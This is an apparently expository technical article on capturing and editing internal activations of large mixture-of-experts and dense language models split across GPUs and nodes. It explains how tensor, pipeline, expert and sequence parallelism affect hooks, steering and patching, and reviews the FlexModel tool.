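# Capturing and editing internal activations in mixture-of-experts models split across many nodes

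## Reading and changing activations in a model too large for one machine

Interpretability research studies how a language model arrives at its output. In much of this work, a researcher runs the model on some text, records the intermediate numbers it computes while predicting the next word, and sometimes changes a few of them to see what depends on them. On a small model this takes a few lines of code, because all of these numbers pass through the memory of one graphics processor (GPU). The largest models with downloadable weights do not fit on one GPU, and often not on a server with eight. The software that runs them splits the model across GPUs, which also splits up the intermediate numbers.

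Size has probably shaped which models researchers study. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% worked on models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, although much stronger open models were available by then. The survey doesn't show how much of this is due to engineering difficulty, cost or habit. But engineering does constrain the work, because above roughly 70 billion parameters (a model's learned numbers, or weights), researchers have to fit their experiments to the way the model must be split to run.

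### One token through one layer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its length is the model's width. An activation is any vector that the model computes for a token between input and output, so the residual stream at a given layer is one of many activations.

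Take the last token of the prompt "The truth is the" as it enters a layer with residual stream $x$. The layer's first block is attention. It makes a normalised copy of $x$ and passes it to a set of attention heads working side by side. Each head compares the token with itself and with every earlier token, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. The block lays the head outputs $o_1, \dots, o_n$ end to end, multiplies them by an output matrix $W^O$, and adds the result to the residual stream:

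$$x' = x + W^O[o_1; o_2; \dots; o_n]$$

The second block is a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. It takes a normalised copy $u$ of $x'$, expands it with one matrix into a long list of intermediate values (neurons), applies a nonlinear function to them, and uses a second matrix to bring the result back to the model's width. In a dense model every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many smaller networks in its place, called experts, and each token uses only a few:

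$$x'' = x' + S(u) + \sum_{i \in C} g_i \, E_i(u)$$

Here $S$ is a shared expert, which processes every token, and the $E_i$ are routed experts, which process a token only if the router puts them in the chosen set $C$. The router is a small network that scores all the routed experts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the rule for one such model. Each routed expert has a learned vector $e_i$, and its score is $s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(u \cdot e_i)$. The router adds a bias $b_i$ to each score, which during training steers tokens away from overloaded experts, and selects the eight experts with the highest totals. The gate $g_i$, which sets how much an expert's output counts, is $s_i$ without the bias, divided by the sum of the eight chosen experts' unbiased scores. An experimenter who records "the router scores" therefore has to specify whether they include the bias.

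Researchers read or replace these values with a hook, a piece of code that runs when the computation reaches a given point. In PyTorch, the library researchers use for most such experiments, a model consists of nested modules. A forward hook, described in PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, runs each time a module has computed its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output.

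Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example using Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Their hook, placed just before the second matrix of one feed-forward network, sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the". This inverts the meaning of the continuation, so the model produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes six lines of code.

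Most experiments with hooks do one of these things:

- **Capture** copies activations out of a run and stores them for later analysis. A researcher might train a small classifier on them, for example, to test whether some fact about the input is already present at layer 20.
- **Activation patching** copies an activation from one run into another run on a different prompt and lets the second run continue. If the second output moves towards the first, the copied activation was carrying something that caused the difference.
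- **Steering** adds a chosen direction $v$ to an activation while the model generates text, so that $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, obtain $v$ by subtracting activations recorded under two contrasting conditions and scaling the difference to length one.

### Two models and the memory they need

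Two models from 2024 are the running examples, because their developers published the models' dimensions and much about how they run them. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Llama 3.1 405B, whose dimensions come from Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is dense. It is a useful control because it has all the problems of splitting without those of routing, so a difficulty that appears in both models is not caused by experts.

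| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Layers | 61 (58 MoE, the first 3 dense) | 126 (all dense) |
| Width of the residual stream | 7,168 | 16,384 |
| Attention heads per layer | 128 | 128 |
| Neurons per feed-forward network | 2,048 in each expert | 53,248 |
| Experts per MoE layer | 256 routed (8 chosen), 1 shared | none |
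| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 1.34 TB | 0.81 TB |

The last row multiplies the number of parameters by two bytes, because models commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number. DeepSeek-V3 needs $671 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 1.34 \times 10^{12}$ bytes and Llama needs $405 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 0.81 \times 10^{12}$. A layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives 1,250 GB for DeepSeek-V3 in binary units, which is the same amount.

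A node is one server with its GPUs. Meta's nodes have eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total, so Llama 3.1 405B needs two such nodes and DeepSeek-V3 needs three. These counts leave out the memory for requests, mainly the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them.

DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 5.5% of its parameters on any one token, but all of its experts have to be in memory because the next token may go to different ones. From the counts in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, one expert has about 44 million parameters, and the experts in all 58 MoE layers have about 656 billion, or 98% of the model's total. Attention accounts for most of the rest, at about 187 million parameters per layer.

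Storing weights in fewer bits helps. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes 671 GB, which is still slightly too much for eight H100s but fits on a node of eight H200s, a later GPU with 141 GB each. vLLM is an open-source inference engine, a program that runs models fast for many users at once, and its *Expert Parallel Deployment* gives a command for this setup. Meta ran Llama 405B with most of its feed-forward weights at 8 bits, but kept the attention layers and the first and last layers at 16 bits.

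This saving has a drawback for interpretability that is hard to detect with the usual tests. Meta found that standard benchmarks looked fine even for a version that occasionally produced corrupted responses, so it compared reward-model scores (automatic quality ratings) on 100,000 responses instead. With some extra safeguards, the lower-precision and original versions had nearly the same distribution of scores. That is decent evidence about outputs, but weak evidence about whether a particular activation at layer 60 stayed the same. A researcher who wants the model at its original precision usually still needs several nodes.

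### Ways of splitting a model

A rank is one process in a group that runs a model together, and it usually drives one GPU. The ways to split the work differ in what each rank gets, and real systems combine several.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019) introduced the standard recipe for transformers, which vLLM also uses. The feed-forward network computes $Y = f(uA)$ and then $Z = YB$, where $f$ is a nonlinear function. The recipe cuts $A$ by columns, so each rank computes some of the neurons completely and can apply $f$ without communicating with the others. Each rank then multiplies its part of $Y$ by the matching rows of $B$, and the ranks add their results to get $Z$. If $A were cut by rows instead, each rank would have only a partial sum for every neuron. The ranks would then have to add their sums before applying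 $f$, because $f(a+b)$ does not in general equal $f(a)+f(b)$.

For example, suppose two ranks split four neurons with values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one coordinate of the output weights them by 1, −1, 2 and 0. Rank 0 holds the first two neurons and computes $1 - 2 = -1$. Rank 1 holds the other two and computes $6 + 0 = 6$. The correct output is the sum, 5, which neither rank has until they communicate.

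Attention splits in the same way, with each head kept whole on one rank. Over eight ranks, each rank of Llama 3.1 405B computes 16 of the 128 heads and 6,656 of the 53,248 neurons in every layer. The ranks add up their results once after attention and once after the feed-forward network in each layer, or 252 times in one pass through the model's layers.

That much communication needs fast links, and links between nodes are slower than links inside one. Pipeline parallelism is therefore used between nodes, giving each group of ranks a consecutive block of layers. In an even split of Llama over two nodes, the first node runs layers 1 to 63 and sends the residual stream to the second, which runs layers 64 to 126. Meta used this combination for 16-bit inference, with tensor parallelism inside each node and pipeline parallelism between the two. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* calls it common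 practice. NVIDIA's *Multi-Node Deployment* recommends the same settings for this model but also documents the alternative, a single tensor-parallel group of 16 ranks across both nodes. In that layout, each rank has 8 heads instead of 16 and all 252 additions use the network between nodes, so a hook written for one layout may be wrong for the other.

Data parallelism gives different requests to different ranks or groups, each with its own copy of the relevant weights. With four copies of a dense model and eight requests, each copy might process two requests independently of the rest. In MoE models, engineers often copy only the attention weights. DeepSeek-V3's attention weights for all 61 layers take up about 23 GB at two bytes per parameter, so one GPU can hold a full set. With this setup, the ranks are no longer independent. vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* explains that they have to run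 their passes in step and synchronise at the expert layers, even when there are fewer requests than ranks.

The ranks have to synchronise because expert parallelism places different experts on different ranks and sends each token to the ranks that hold its experts. With eight ranks, each holds 32 of the 256 routed experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer. vLLM's documentation describes a mixed layout for eight GPUs, in which four data-parallel groups of two ranks each handle different requests. Within a group, each rank computes half of the attention heads, which is 64 heads for DeepSeek-V3. The experts are split across all eight ranks. DeepSeek's own published layout for generating text uses 320 GPUs, with one expert on each.

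Sequence parallelism splits the tokens of a batch across the ranks of a tensor-parallel group for part of each layer. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to save memory when training with tensor parallelism. In plain tensor parallelism, every rank repeats the normalisation and the residual addition for all tokens. With sequence parallelism over four ranks and a prompt of 4,000 tokens, each rank does that work for only 1,000 tokens, and the ranks exchange what they need before the next matrix multiplication. The term's meaning varies across software. AMD's *ATOM Distributed Inference Guide*, for example, uses it for a scheme that runs with tensor parallelism switched off.

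### All-reduce, dispatch and combine

Tensor parallelism combines the ranks' results with an all-reduce, which adds their tensors (arrays of numbers) element by element and gives every rank the sum. In the toy case, the two ranks hold −1 and 6 before the all-reduce, and both hold 5 after it. Every rank has the same role in an all-reduce, and the amount of data moved doesn't depend on which tokens are being processed.

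In expert parallelism, the communication between ranks depends on which experts each token is routed to. Dispatch sends the token's vector to the ranks that hold its chosen experts, and combine returns the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its gate. Suppose eight ranks hold 32 experts each, numbered from 0, and a token on rank 2 goes to experts 5, 40, 41, 100, 130, 131, 200 and 250. Dispatch sends its vector to ranks 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Ranks 1 and 4 run two experts on it, and the other four run one. Rank 5 does not receive the vector, and rank 2, which computed the token's attention, runs none of its routed experts. After the combine step, rank 2 has the weighted sum of the eight expert outputs, but it never has the separate outputs.

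Engines implement dispatch and combine in different ways. vLLM's default method uses general-purpose operations for both. It dispatches tokens with an all-gather, which gives every rank the tokens of all the others, and combines results with a reduce-scatter, which adds them up and leaves each rank with its own share of the sum. The model's output is the same whichever method is used, but a hook placed just after dispatch may capture every token in the batch under one method and only the tokens routed to that rank's experts under another.

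### Replicated, sharded, partial or absent

Under any layout, a hook operates on the value as it exists on the rank where the hook runs. A value is *replicated* if every rank in the group holds it whole, *sharded* if each holds a slice, and *partial* if each holds one term of a sum that the ranks have yet to add up. PyTorch's *torch.distributed.tensor* (2025) defines these three "placements" for distributed tensors, along with the communication that converts one into another. Under pipeline or expert parallelism, a rank may also hold no part of the value.

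| State | Example | How to obtain the whole value |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | Residual stream after an all-reduce, under plain tensor parallelism | Read it on any rank of the group |
| Sharded | Llama's 128 heads, 16 on each of eight ranks | All-gather |
| Partial | Output of $W^O$ before the all-reduce | All-reduce |
| Absent | Layer 100 of Llama, seen from the first of two nodes | Fetch it from a rank that has it |

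In the tensor-parallel scheme of Shoeybi and colleagues, the head outputs and neurons are split across devices, but every rank holds the whole residual stream because each repeats the residual addition. Desai and colleagues write that under tensor parallelism "hidden states are sharded across devices", which in this scheme is true only of the head outputs and neurons. A hook on the residual stream can therefore work unchanged on a split model, while a hook on the head outputs, one step earlier in the same layer, reads a sixteenth or an eighth of what its author expects.

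A partial value is easier to mistake for the finished value than a slice is, because it has the right shape. Before the all-reduce, each of Llama's eight ranks holds an attention output vector with the full 16,384 numbers, but nearly all of them are wrong. If the same hook adds a steering vector $v$ on all eight ranks at that point, the all-reduce sums the copies and adds $8v$ to the output instead of $v$.

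Editing a slice can also go wrong without raising an error. Suppose the three-neuron edit from Llama 3.1 8B runs under tensor parallelism over eight ranks. The network has 14,336 neurons, so each rank holds 1,792 of them. Neuron 394 is on rank 0, neuron 5490 is on rank 3 at local position 114, and neuron 8929 is on rank 4 at local position 1,761. The original code indexes position 5490 on every rank, which is out of range, so it stops with an error. If the experiment had edited only neuron 394, the code would have run without an error and set a different neuron to 10 on each of the eight ranks, seven of them unrelated to the experiment.

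PyTorch's distributed tensors can guard against this because they record their placement. A researcher can request the local piece or the full tensor, and the library handles the communication. But when a researcher wraps an ordinary tensor in this type, PyTorch by default doesn't check the stated placement, and according to its documentation, the behaviour is undefined if that placement is wrong.

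The state can also differ between directions of the split. With Llama on two nodes, the residual stream at layer 100 is replicated across the second node's eight ranks and absent from the first node's eight. Settings can change the state too. When vLLM's expert-parallel option is on, each expert's output is whole on the rank that holds the expert and absent elsewhere. When it is off, vLLM slices every expert across all the ranks, so each rank holds a partial value of the output.

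## The residual stream when layers are split across processors

Most experiments read or edit the residual stream, and under plain tensor parallelism it is the easiest value to work with because every rank has a whole copy. But each rank computes only part of what an attention or feed-forward block adds to the stream, and the point where the ranks sum these parts depends on the software. An edit on the wrong side of that point changes the stream by the wrong amount, usually without an error message.

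### How a split block computes its output

Take a feed-forward block with input $u$, first matrix $A$, nonlinear function $f$ and second matrix $B$, on eight ranks numbered 0 to 7. The scheme of Shoeybi and colleagues cuts $A$ into eight groups of columns and $B$ into eight groups of rows:

$$A = [A_0, A_1, \dots, A_7], \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} B_0 \\ B_1 \\ \vdots \\ B_7 \end{bmatrix}$$

Every rank starts with the whole of $u$. Rank $r$ computes one eighth of the neurons, $h_r = f(uA_r)$, and multiplies them by the rows of $B$ that belong to the same neurons, which gives $p_r = h_r B_r$. By the rule for multiplying matrices in blocks, the block's output $z$ is

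$$z = f(uA)\,B = [h_0, \dots, h_7]\,B = \sum_{r=0}^{7} h_r B_r = \sum_{r=0}^{7} p_r$$

The all-reduce computes this sum, and each rank then adds $z$ to its own copy of the stream. Attention works the same way, with heads in place of neurons and $W^O$ in place of $B$. The scheme is still current, as *Canzona* (2026), a paper on training optimisers, describes the same cuts and the same single all-reduce per block. Eight ranks is also realistic, since vLLM (2025) gives eight-way tensor parallelism as the setup for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a successor to DeepSeek-V3, on a node of eight H200s.

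For a feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 405B, hooks at successive points find the following:

| Hook point | What each of the eight ranks has | State |
|---|---|---|
| Block input $u$ | The same 16,384 numbers | Replicated |
| Neurons $h_r$ | 6,656 of the 53,248 neurons | Sharded |
| Output of the second matrix, $p_r$ | 16,384 numbers, different on each rank | Partial |
| After the all-reduce, $z$ and the updated stream | The same 16,384 numbers | Replicated |

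The formula simplifies Llama's feed-forward network, which computes two lists of values from $u$, called gate and up, and multiplies them element by element to get the neurons. vLLM stores the gate and up matrices as one but splits each separately at the same columns, so each rank can do its share of the multiplication alone. The combined layer on rank 0 therefore outputs 6,656 gate values followed by 6,656 up values. If a researcher gathers this output from all ranks and joins it in rank order, gate and up values alternate in blocks, which is not their order on a single GPU.

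The vocabulary is also split across processors at the start and end of the residual stream. AWS Neuron's *Tensor Parallelism (TP)*, part of the documentation for Amazon's AI chips, gives an example with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on eight ranks. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 entries, and each rank stores the starting vectors for 25,136 of them. For any token, one rank looks up the vector and the other seven produce zeros. A sum over the ranks then replaces those zeros with the vector. After the last layer, each rank scores only its own 25,136 candidates for the next token.

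### Adding a vector exactly once

If a hook adds a steering vector $v$ to the partial output on every rank, the all-reduce computes

$$\sum_{r=0}^{7} (p_r + v) = z + 8v$$

The factor is the number of ranks in the tensor-parallel group. It would be 16 for Llama in a single group across two nodes, and 2 in the mixed layout with four groups of two ranks. Tuning can hide the mistake because researchers often choose the steering strength $\alpha$ by trying several values. With eight ranks, they would settle on a value eight times too small. The published $\alpha$ would then be wrong for anyone with a different layout.

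Replacing a value has the same problem, since writing a recorded vector $h^*$ on every rank produces $8h^*$. Multiplying every partial vector by the same matrix $M$ does work, because $\sum M p_r = M \sum p_r$. A researcher can therefore halve a block's output, or remove its component along some direction, before or after the all-reduce. Applying a threshold before the all-reduce can give the wrong answer. If two ranks hold −1 and 6, setting negative numbers to zero before summing gives 6 instead of 5.

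The opposite mistake is to wait for the all-reduce and then add $v$ on rank 0 only. In the next block, rank 0 computes its heads or neurons from $x + v$, while the other seven ranks compute theirs from $x$. The all-reduce adds up these results and gives every rank the same sum, so rank 0's copy of the stream still differs from the others by exactly $v$, apart from rounding, through all the remaining layers. At the end, rank 0 computes scores for its eighth of the vocabulary from the steered stream, while the others use the unsteered one. A check on rank 0 would find $v$ where it should be, even though no run of the unsplit model would give this output.

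A toy example shows the sizes of these errors. One coordinate of the stream is 10 before the edit, $v$ adds 1 to it, and in the next block each rank contributes 0.1 times its own copy.

| Edit | Coordinate after the edit | After the next block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 |
| $v$ added once, correctly | 11 | 19.8 |
| $v$ on all eight ranks before the all-reduce | 18 | 32.4 |
| $v$ on rank 0 only, after the all-reduce | 11 on rank 0, 10 elsewhere | 19.1 on rank 0, 18.1 elsewhere |

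An edit is correct if it is made either on every rank after the all-reduce or on exactly one rank before it. Adding $v/8$ on all eight ranks before the all-reduce is equivalent to adding $v$ on one. Editing after the all-reduce is usually better because the hook can then apply any function to the finished value. All ranks must make the same edit, though, so an edit that adds random noise needs the same random seed on every rank.

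### Where the all-reduce happens in real code

In vLLM, the `RowParallelLinear` module multiplies by the second matrix. According to vLLM's code, the module then performs the all-reduce if the `reduce_results` setting is on, and otherwise returns the partial sum. With the setting on, a forward hook on this module gets the finished block output, so adding $v$ on every rank is correct.

vLLM's code for DeepSeek-V3.2 on NVIDIA GPUs uses the module with the setting off. The partial sum leaves the module, and one fused operation then does the all-reduce, adds the result to the stream and normalises it for the next block. A hook that was correct on the module in Llama now adds $8v$. The same model code also serves GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, according to vLLM, and vLLM keeps a version of the fused operation in its common code for other models to use.

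The fast version of the fused operation also writes the updated residual stream over the partial block output, in the same buffer. If a hook saves a reference to that buffer instead of a copy, the saved "block output" will later contain the residual stream. Cloning the tensor inside the hook prevents this.

vLLM can also introduce this fusion when it compiles a model whose source code has a separate all-reduce. As of November 2026, vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* lists it as on by default for tensor parallelism on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, with a speed-up of 5–20%. It applies only to small numbers of tokens, so the finished block output may exist as a separate value in memory for a long prompt and not for a short one. A researcher who needs it can turn the fusion off with one option (`fuse_allreduce_rms=False`). The documentation also warns that the fusion is currently broken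 in combination with data or pipeline parallelism, which includes the usual two-node layout for Llama 3.1 405B.

### A stream stored as two tensors

In many implementations, a layer returns the updated residual stream. A Llama layer in vLLM instead returns two tensors, `hidden_states` and `residual`. `residual` is the stream after attention, and `hidden_states` is the feed-forward output. The code hasn't yet added them together, so the updated stream is their sum.

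vLLM delays the addition so that it can combine it with the next layer's normalisation. FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, documents an operation of this kind. It first adds the input to `residual`, which at that moment becomes the true stream, and then overwrites the input with a normalised copy. A newer version of vLLM's Llama layer still returns the two tensors separately, and so does a copy of its DeepSeek model file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

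A hook that takes the first returned tensor at layer 100 of Llama therefore captures only the output of one feed-forward block, while the residual stream at that point is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of 200 blocks. This error is easy to miss because the captured tensor has the right shape and is a real activation, so a classifier trained on it may well partly work.

vLLM's own capture code handles this correctly. It exists for EAGLE-3, a technique in which a small model guesses upcoming tokens from the large model's activations, and it stores `hidden_states + residual`. To steer, a hook should add $v$ to one of the two tensors, since adding it to both gives $2v$. To replace the stream with a recorded vector $h^*$, it can write $h^*$ into `residual` and zeros into `hidden_states`. Writing $h^*$ into `hidden_states` alone would leave the old stream in place and add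 $h^*$ on top.

In places, the DeepSeek-V3.2 code leaves `hidden_states` as a partial sum on each rank while `residual` is whole on every rank. Adding $v$ to `residual` on all eight ranks is correct there, but adding it to `hidden_states` on all eight gives $8v$ once the partial sums are combined. Adding the two tensors on a single rank also doesn't give the true stream, so a capture needs its own all-reduce on `hidden_states` first.

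When the model runs in float16, a 16-bit format that overflows at fairly small values, the code in the DeepSeek file on Hugging Face also divides the whole stream by a constant called the routed scaling factor. The normalisation before each block cancels this out, so the model's output is nearly unaffected. But with a factor of 2.5, a steering vector $v$ recorded in another format would act like $2.5v$.

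### Streams divided by token or by request

With sequence parallelism, each rank holds activations for only some of the tokens between blocks. A common form of all-reduce is a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. Korthikanti and colleagues do the reduce-scatter at the end of a block and delay the all-gather until the next block needs every token, so the total amount of data moved stays the same.

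Between blocks, each vector in the stream still has its full width, but it exists on only one rank. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens on eight ranks, rank 0 has tokens 0 to 499 and rank 7 has tokens 3,500 to 3,999. A hook that adds $v$ to every token works unchanged, since each token gets $v$ once. A hook that uses the index −1 to add $v$ to the last token of the prompt will instead edit the last token on each rank, so it changes eight tokens (499, 999, 1,499 and so on). If the hook sits before the reduce-scatter, the $8v$ error still occurs.

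The layout can change during a single response. AWS Neuron splits tokens across ranks while the model processes the prompt, but keeps every token on every rank during generation, because each request then adds only one token at a time. A hook tested only on generated tokens could therefore fail on prompts.

vLLM's version is a compiler step that applies only above a minimum number of tokens. The threshold is a set amount of memory per GPU times the number of ranks, divided by the memory that one token's vector takes. For Intel GPUs the code sets this amount at 8 MiB. With Llama 3.1 405B's width and eight ranks, that gives

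$$\frac{8 \times 8 \times 1{,}048{,}576}{16{,}384 \times 2} = 2{,}048 \text{ tokens}$$

In June 2026 vLLM's documentation listed sequence parallelism as off by default, but by November it no longer did. A hook shouldn't depend on such settings. It can compare the number of rows in its tensor with the number of tokens in the batch and treat a mismatch as a sign that the stream may be split.

Data-parallel attention, which engineers often use for DeepSeek-V3, divides the stream by request. If each of eight ranks has its own copy of the attention weights, only one rank has the stream for a given request, and it has the whole stream. The other seven have streams of the same width for other requests. Code that captures "the first request" on every rank would return activations from eight different requests, and joining them along the width would produce nonsense. Adding $v$ on all ranks steers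 every user's request, so steering only one requires finding the rank that has it. Attention in this layout needs no all-reduce, so the $8v$ error can't occur there. A rank with no requests still runs forward passes, so a hook on it may record filler data.

### Layers on different nodes

In vLLM's Llama code, each pipeline stage (a group of ranks holding consecutive layers) has a start layer and an end layer. The first stage also holds the table of starting vectors, and the last also holds the final normalisation and the matrix that scores the next token.

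Each stage builds only its own layers and fills the rest of the list with placeholders. With Llama split evenly over two nodes, a researcher can attach a hook to layer 100 on the first node without getting an error, but the placeholder never runs, so the capture is empty. DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers don't divide evenly by two or three. yuanlehome's *深入 vLLM Pipeline Parallelism*, a Chinese-language guide to the code, explains that users can set the number of layers per stage with an environment variable. With 21, 20 and 20 layers on three nodes, layer 41 is the last on the second node and layer 42 is the first on the third. Hooks should read each stage's layer range from the running model instead of calculating it.

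The engine itself can also mislabel layers. In the older version of vLLM's Llama code, the EAGLE-3 capture code saves the stream after layers 2, 63 and 123 of a 126-layer model by default, but the loop counts layers from the start of each stage. If the model were split across two nodes, the first would capture the stream after layer 2 and then discard it, because it passes on only the two tensors that the next stage needs. The second node has just 63 layers, so its count would never reach 63 or 123. It would return one capture, labelled as layer 2 but taken after layer 65.

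The first node sends `hidden_states` and `residual` to the second as separate tensors. For Llama at 16-bit precision, together they take up 64 KiB per token, or 262 MB for a prompt of 4,000 tokens. An edit on the first node reaches the second automatically because it is part of the stream.

Every rank in a stage has the same stream, so if each rank sent all of it, the same data would be sent eight times. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a scatter and gather step that avoids this. Each rank sends an eighth of the tensor, and the receiving node reassembles it. If someone had added $v$ on rank 0 only, this step would make the copies identical again but keep only an eighth of the edit.

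Some experiments have to send more than the residual stream between nodes. For example, an edit at layer 100 may depend on a value at layer 20. One pass is enough, since layer 20 runs first, but the node holding layer 20 has to send the value separately, and the node holding layer 100 has to wait for it. The extra data can be small. If a classifier at layer 20 decides whether to steer at layer 100, the first node only has to send that decision, which is one number per token.

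An edit at layer 20 that depends on layer 100 needs a second pass on any hardware, because layer 100 hasn't run yet when the model reaches layer 20. If layer 20 is on one node and layer 100 is on a second, the edit also needs a transfer from the second node back to the first, against the usual direction. If the first node saved the residual stream at layer 20, the second pass can start there. It has to rerun every later layer and replace the keys and values those layers stored for the affected tokens.

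During generation, the second pass can be avoided if steering can start one token late. The last stage picks each new token and sends it to the other stages, which need it before they can start on the next. A classifier at layer 100 could send its decision along with the token, in time for layer 20 to steer the next one.

### FlexModel

Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023), in *FlexModel*, presented what appears to be the first general tool for this problem. Their software wraps a PyTorch model and lets a researcher write an edit as if the model ran on one GPU. The researcher names a module, gives the shape that its full output should have, and supplies a function. When the model reaches that module, the software does the following:

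1. It takes the local tensor out of the module's output on every rank.
2. It gathers the slices within each tensor-parallel group, then joins the results from the data-parallel copies along the batch.
3. One rank runs the researcher's function once on the full tensor.
4. The software scatters the edited tensor back in the reverse order, and each rank continues with its part.

This solves the indexing problem for split neurons. A function that sets neuron 5490 to 10 gets all the neurons in their usual order, so nobody has to work out which rank holds that neuron. It also prevents the ranks from running different edits. With four data-parallel copies that process four sequences each, the function gets a batch of 16.

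The software checks a tensor's shape against the expected shape to determine whether it is a slice. This check can't distinguish a partial sum from the finished value, because both have the same shape. The result is correct if the module includes its all-reduce, but if the all-reduce happens later, as in vLLM's DeepSeek-V3.2 code, a tool built this way would accept the partial sum as the finished value.

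Choi and colleagues tested the software in two interpretability experiments. In the first, they searched Llama-2-70B for induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They gave the model 50 random tokens twice in a row, measured how strongly each head attended 49 tokens back, where the token to copy would be, and found candidates in the middle layers. In the second, which they call a toy experiment, they trained small probes on the residual stream of Llama-2-13B to predict the model's final output from each layer.

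These experiments show that the interface works on real models, but the larger one provides little evidence about tensor parallelism. It used fully sharded data parallelism, in which four GPUs each store a quarter of the weights and fetch the rest as needed. Each GPU computes whole activations for its own inputs, so the interface doesn't have to gather slices of a vector. The paper also doesn't compare captured values with those from an unsplit model, which would have been the most direct test.

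The speed test does use tensor parallelism. Choi and colleagues built an artificial model of 32 linear layers, split alternately by columns and by rows across four A100 GPUs, and put a hook on every layer.

| Setup | Time per step | Compared with no hooks |
|---|---|---|
| No hooks | 0.12 s | 1× |
| Gathering only | 0.40 s | 3.2× |
| Gathering, then copying to ordinary CPU memory | 6.07 s | 49× |
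| Gathering, then copying through pinned CPU memory | 2.63 s | 21× |

Pinned memory is CPU memory reserved for faster transfers from the GPU. Gathering was fast enough for research, and copying to the CPU took most of the time. The ratios would probably be lower in a real model, which does more computation between hooks. But these GPUs shared fast links, and no reported test used more than four GPUs, although the software is also meant to run across several nodes.

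All captured activations end up in the CPU memory of rank 0, which is a problem for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. For a 4,000-token prompt, the neuron activations of one layer take 426 MB at two bytes each, and those of all 126 layers take 54 GB. Many edits don't require gathering activations. For example, the rank that holds a neuron can set it to 10 without involving the other ranks.

A more basic limit for mixture-of-experts models is that FlexModel's interface takes the sizes of the tensor, pipeline and data-parallel groups but has no setting for expert parallelism. FlexModel also does not gather activations across pipeline stages, since each layer's activations exist on only one stage. A hook can leave a value in shared storage for a later hook, but the paper describes no way for a hook on another stage to read that value before the pass ends.

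In July 2026, FlexModel's *Introduction* still described it as a new framework that lacked some high-level features and supported only three kinds of parallelism. This suggests little development since the paper, though someone may still maintain it. nnsight, the library from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, also gathers split values automatically. vLLM-Lens, a newer tool, captures the stream on a single rank because the copies on the other ranks are the same.

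## Attention heads and compressed attention

Every rank has the whole residual stream, but under tensor parallelism each attention head is on only one rank. Once a researcher has found that rank and the head's position on it, editing the head is simple. Finding which tokens the head attends to is harder, because fast attention code never stores the attention weights and DeepSeek's models don't cache separate keys and values for each head.

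### Finding a head

Tensor parallelism deals out heads in consecutive blocks. If a layer has $N$ heads and the group has $P$ ranks, each rank holds $n = N/P$ heads. Counting from 0, head $i$ is at

$$\text{rank } r = \lfloor i/n \rfloor, \qquad \text{local index } l = i \bmod n$$

and in the other direction $i = rn + l$. With 128 heads on eight ranks, $n$ is 16, so head 77 is on rank 4 at local index 13. A head's output in Llama 3.1 405B has 128 numbers, so head 77 takes up positions 1,664 to 1,791 of the 2,048 head-output numbers on that rank. With 16 ranks, the same head is on rank 9 at local index 5. DeepSeek used four-way tensor parallelism for attention when serving its model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which gives each rank 32 heads and puts head 77 on rank 2.

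Here $r$ is a position within the tensor-parallel group. If Llama runs as two pipeline stages of eight ranks, head 77 of layer 100 is at position 4 of the second group, which is usually rank 12 overall. The number of heads also has to be divisible by the number of ranks in the group. In the discussion *Total number of attention heads (X) must be divisible by tensor parallel*, a user reports getting an error when splitting Falcon-7B over two GPUs in vLLM, because the model has 71 heads.

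Keys and values need a separate mapping. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 query heads but eight key-value heads, each shared by 16 consecutive query heads. This design, grouped-query attention, makes the KV cache 16 times smaller. Query head $i$ uses key-value head $\lfloor i/16 \rfloor$, so query head 77 uses key-value head 4. The heads divide evenly across eight ranks, so each rank gets 16 query heads and the one key-value head they share.

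With 16 ranks, there are fewer key-value heads than ranks, so the engine copies them. SemiAnalysis' *KV head replication* explains that each rank then has the keys and values for its own query heads and doesn't need to fetch them. Its example is Qwen3.5, which has two key-value heads, so on eight ranks, four ranks need the same one. For Llama on 16 ranks, ranks 8 and 9 both hold key-value head 4. An edit to that head's keys has to run on both ranks, or half of the 16 query heads that use it will still use the old keys. Gathering keys from all ranks returns two copies of each of the eight distinct heads.

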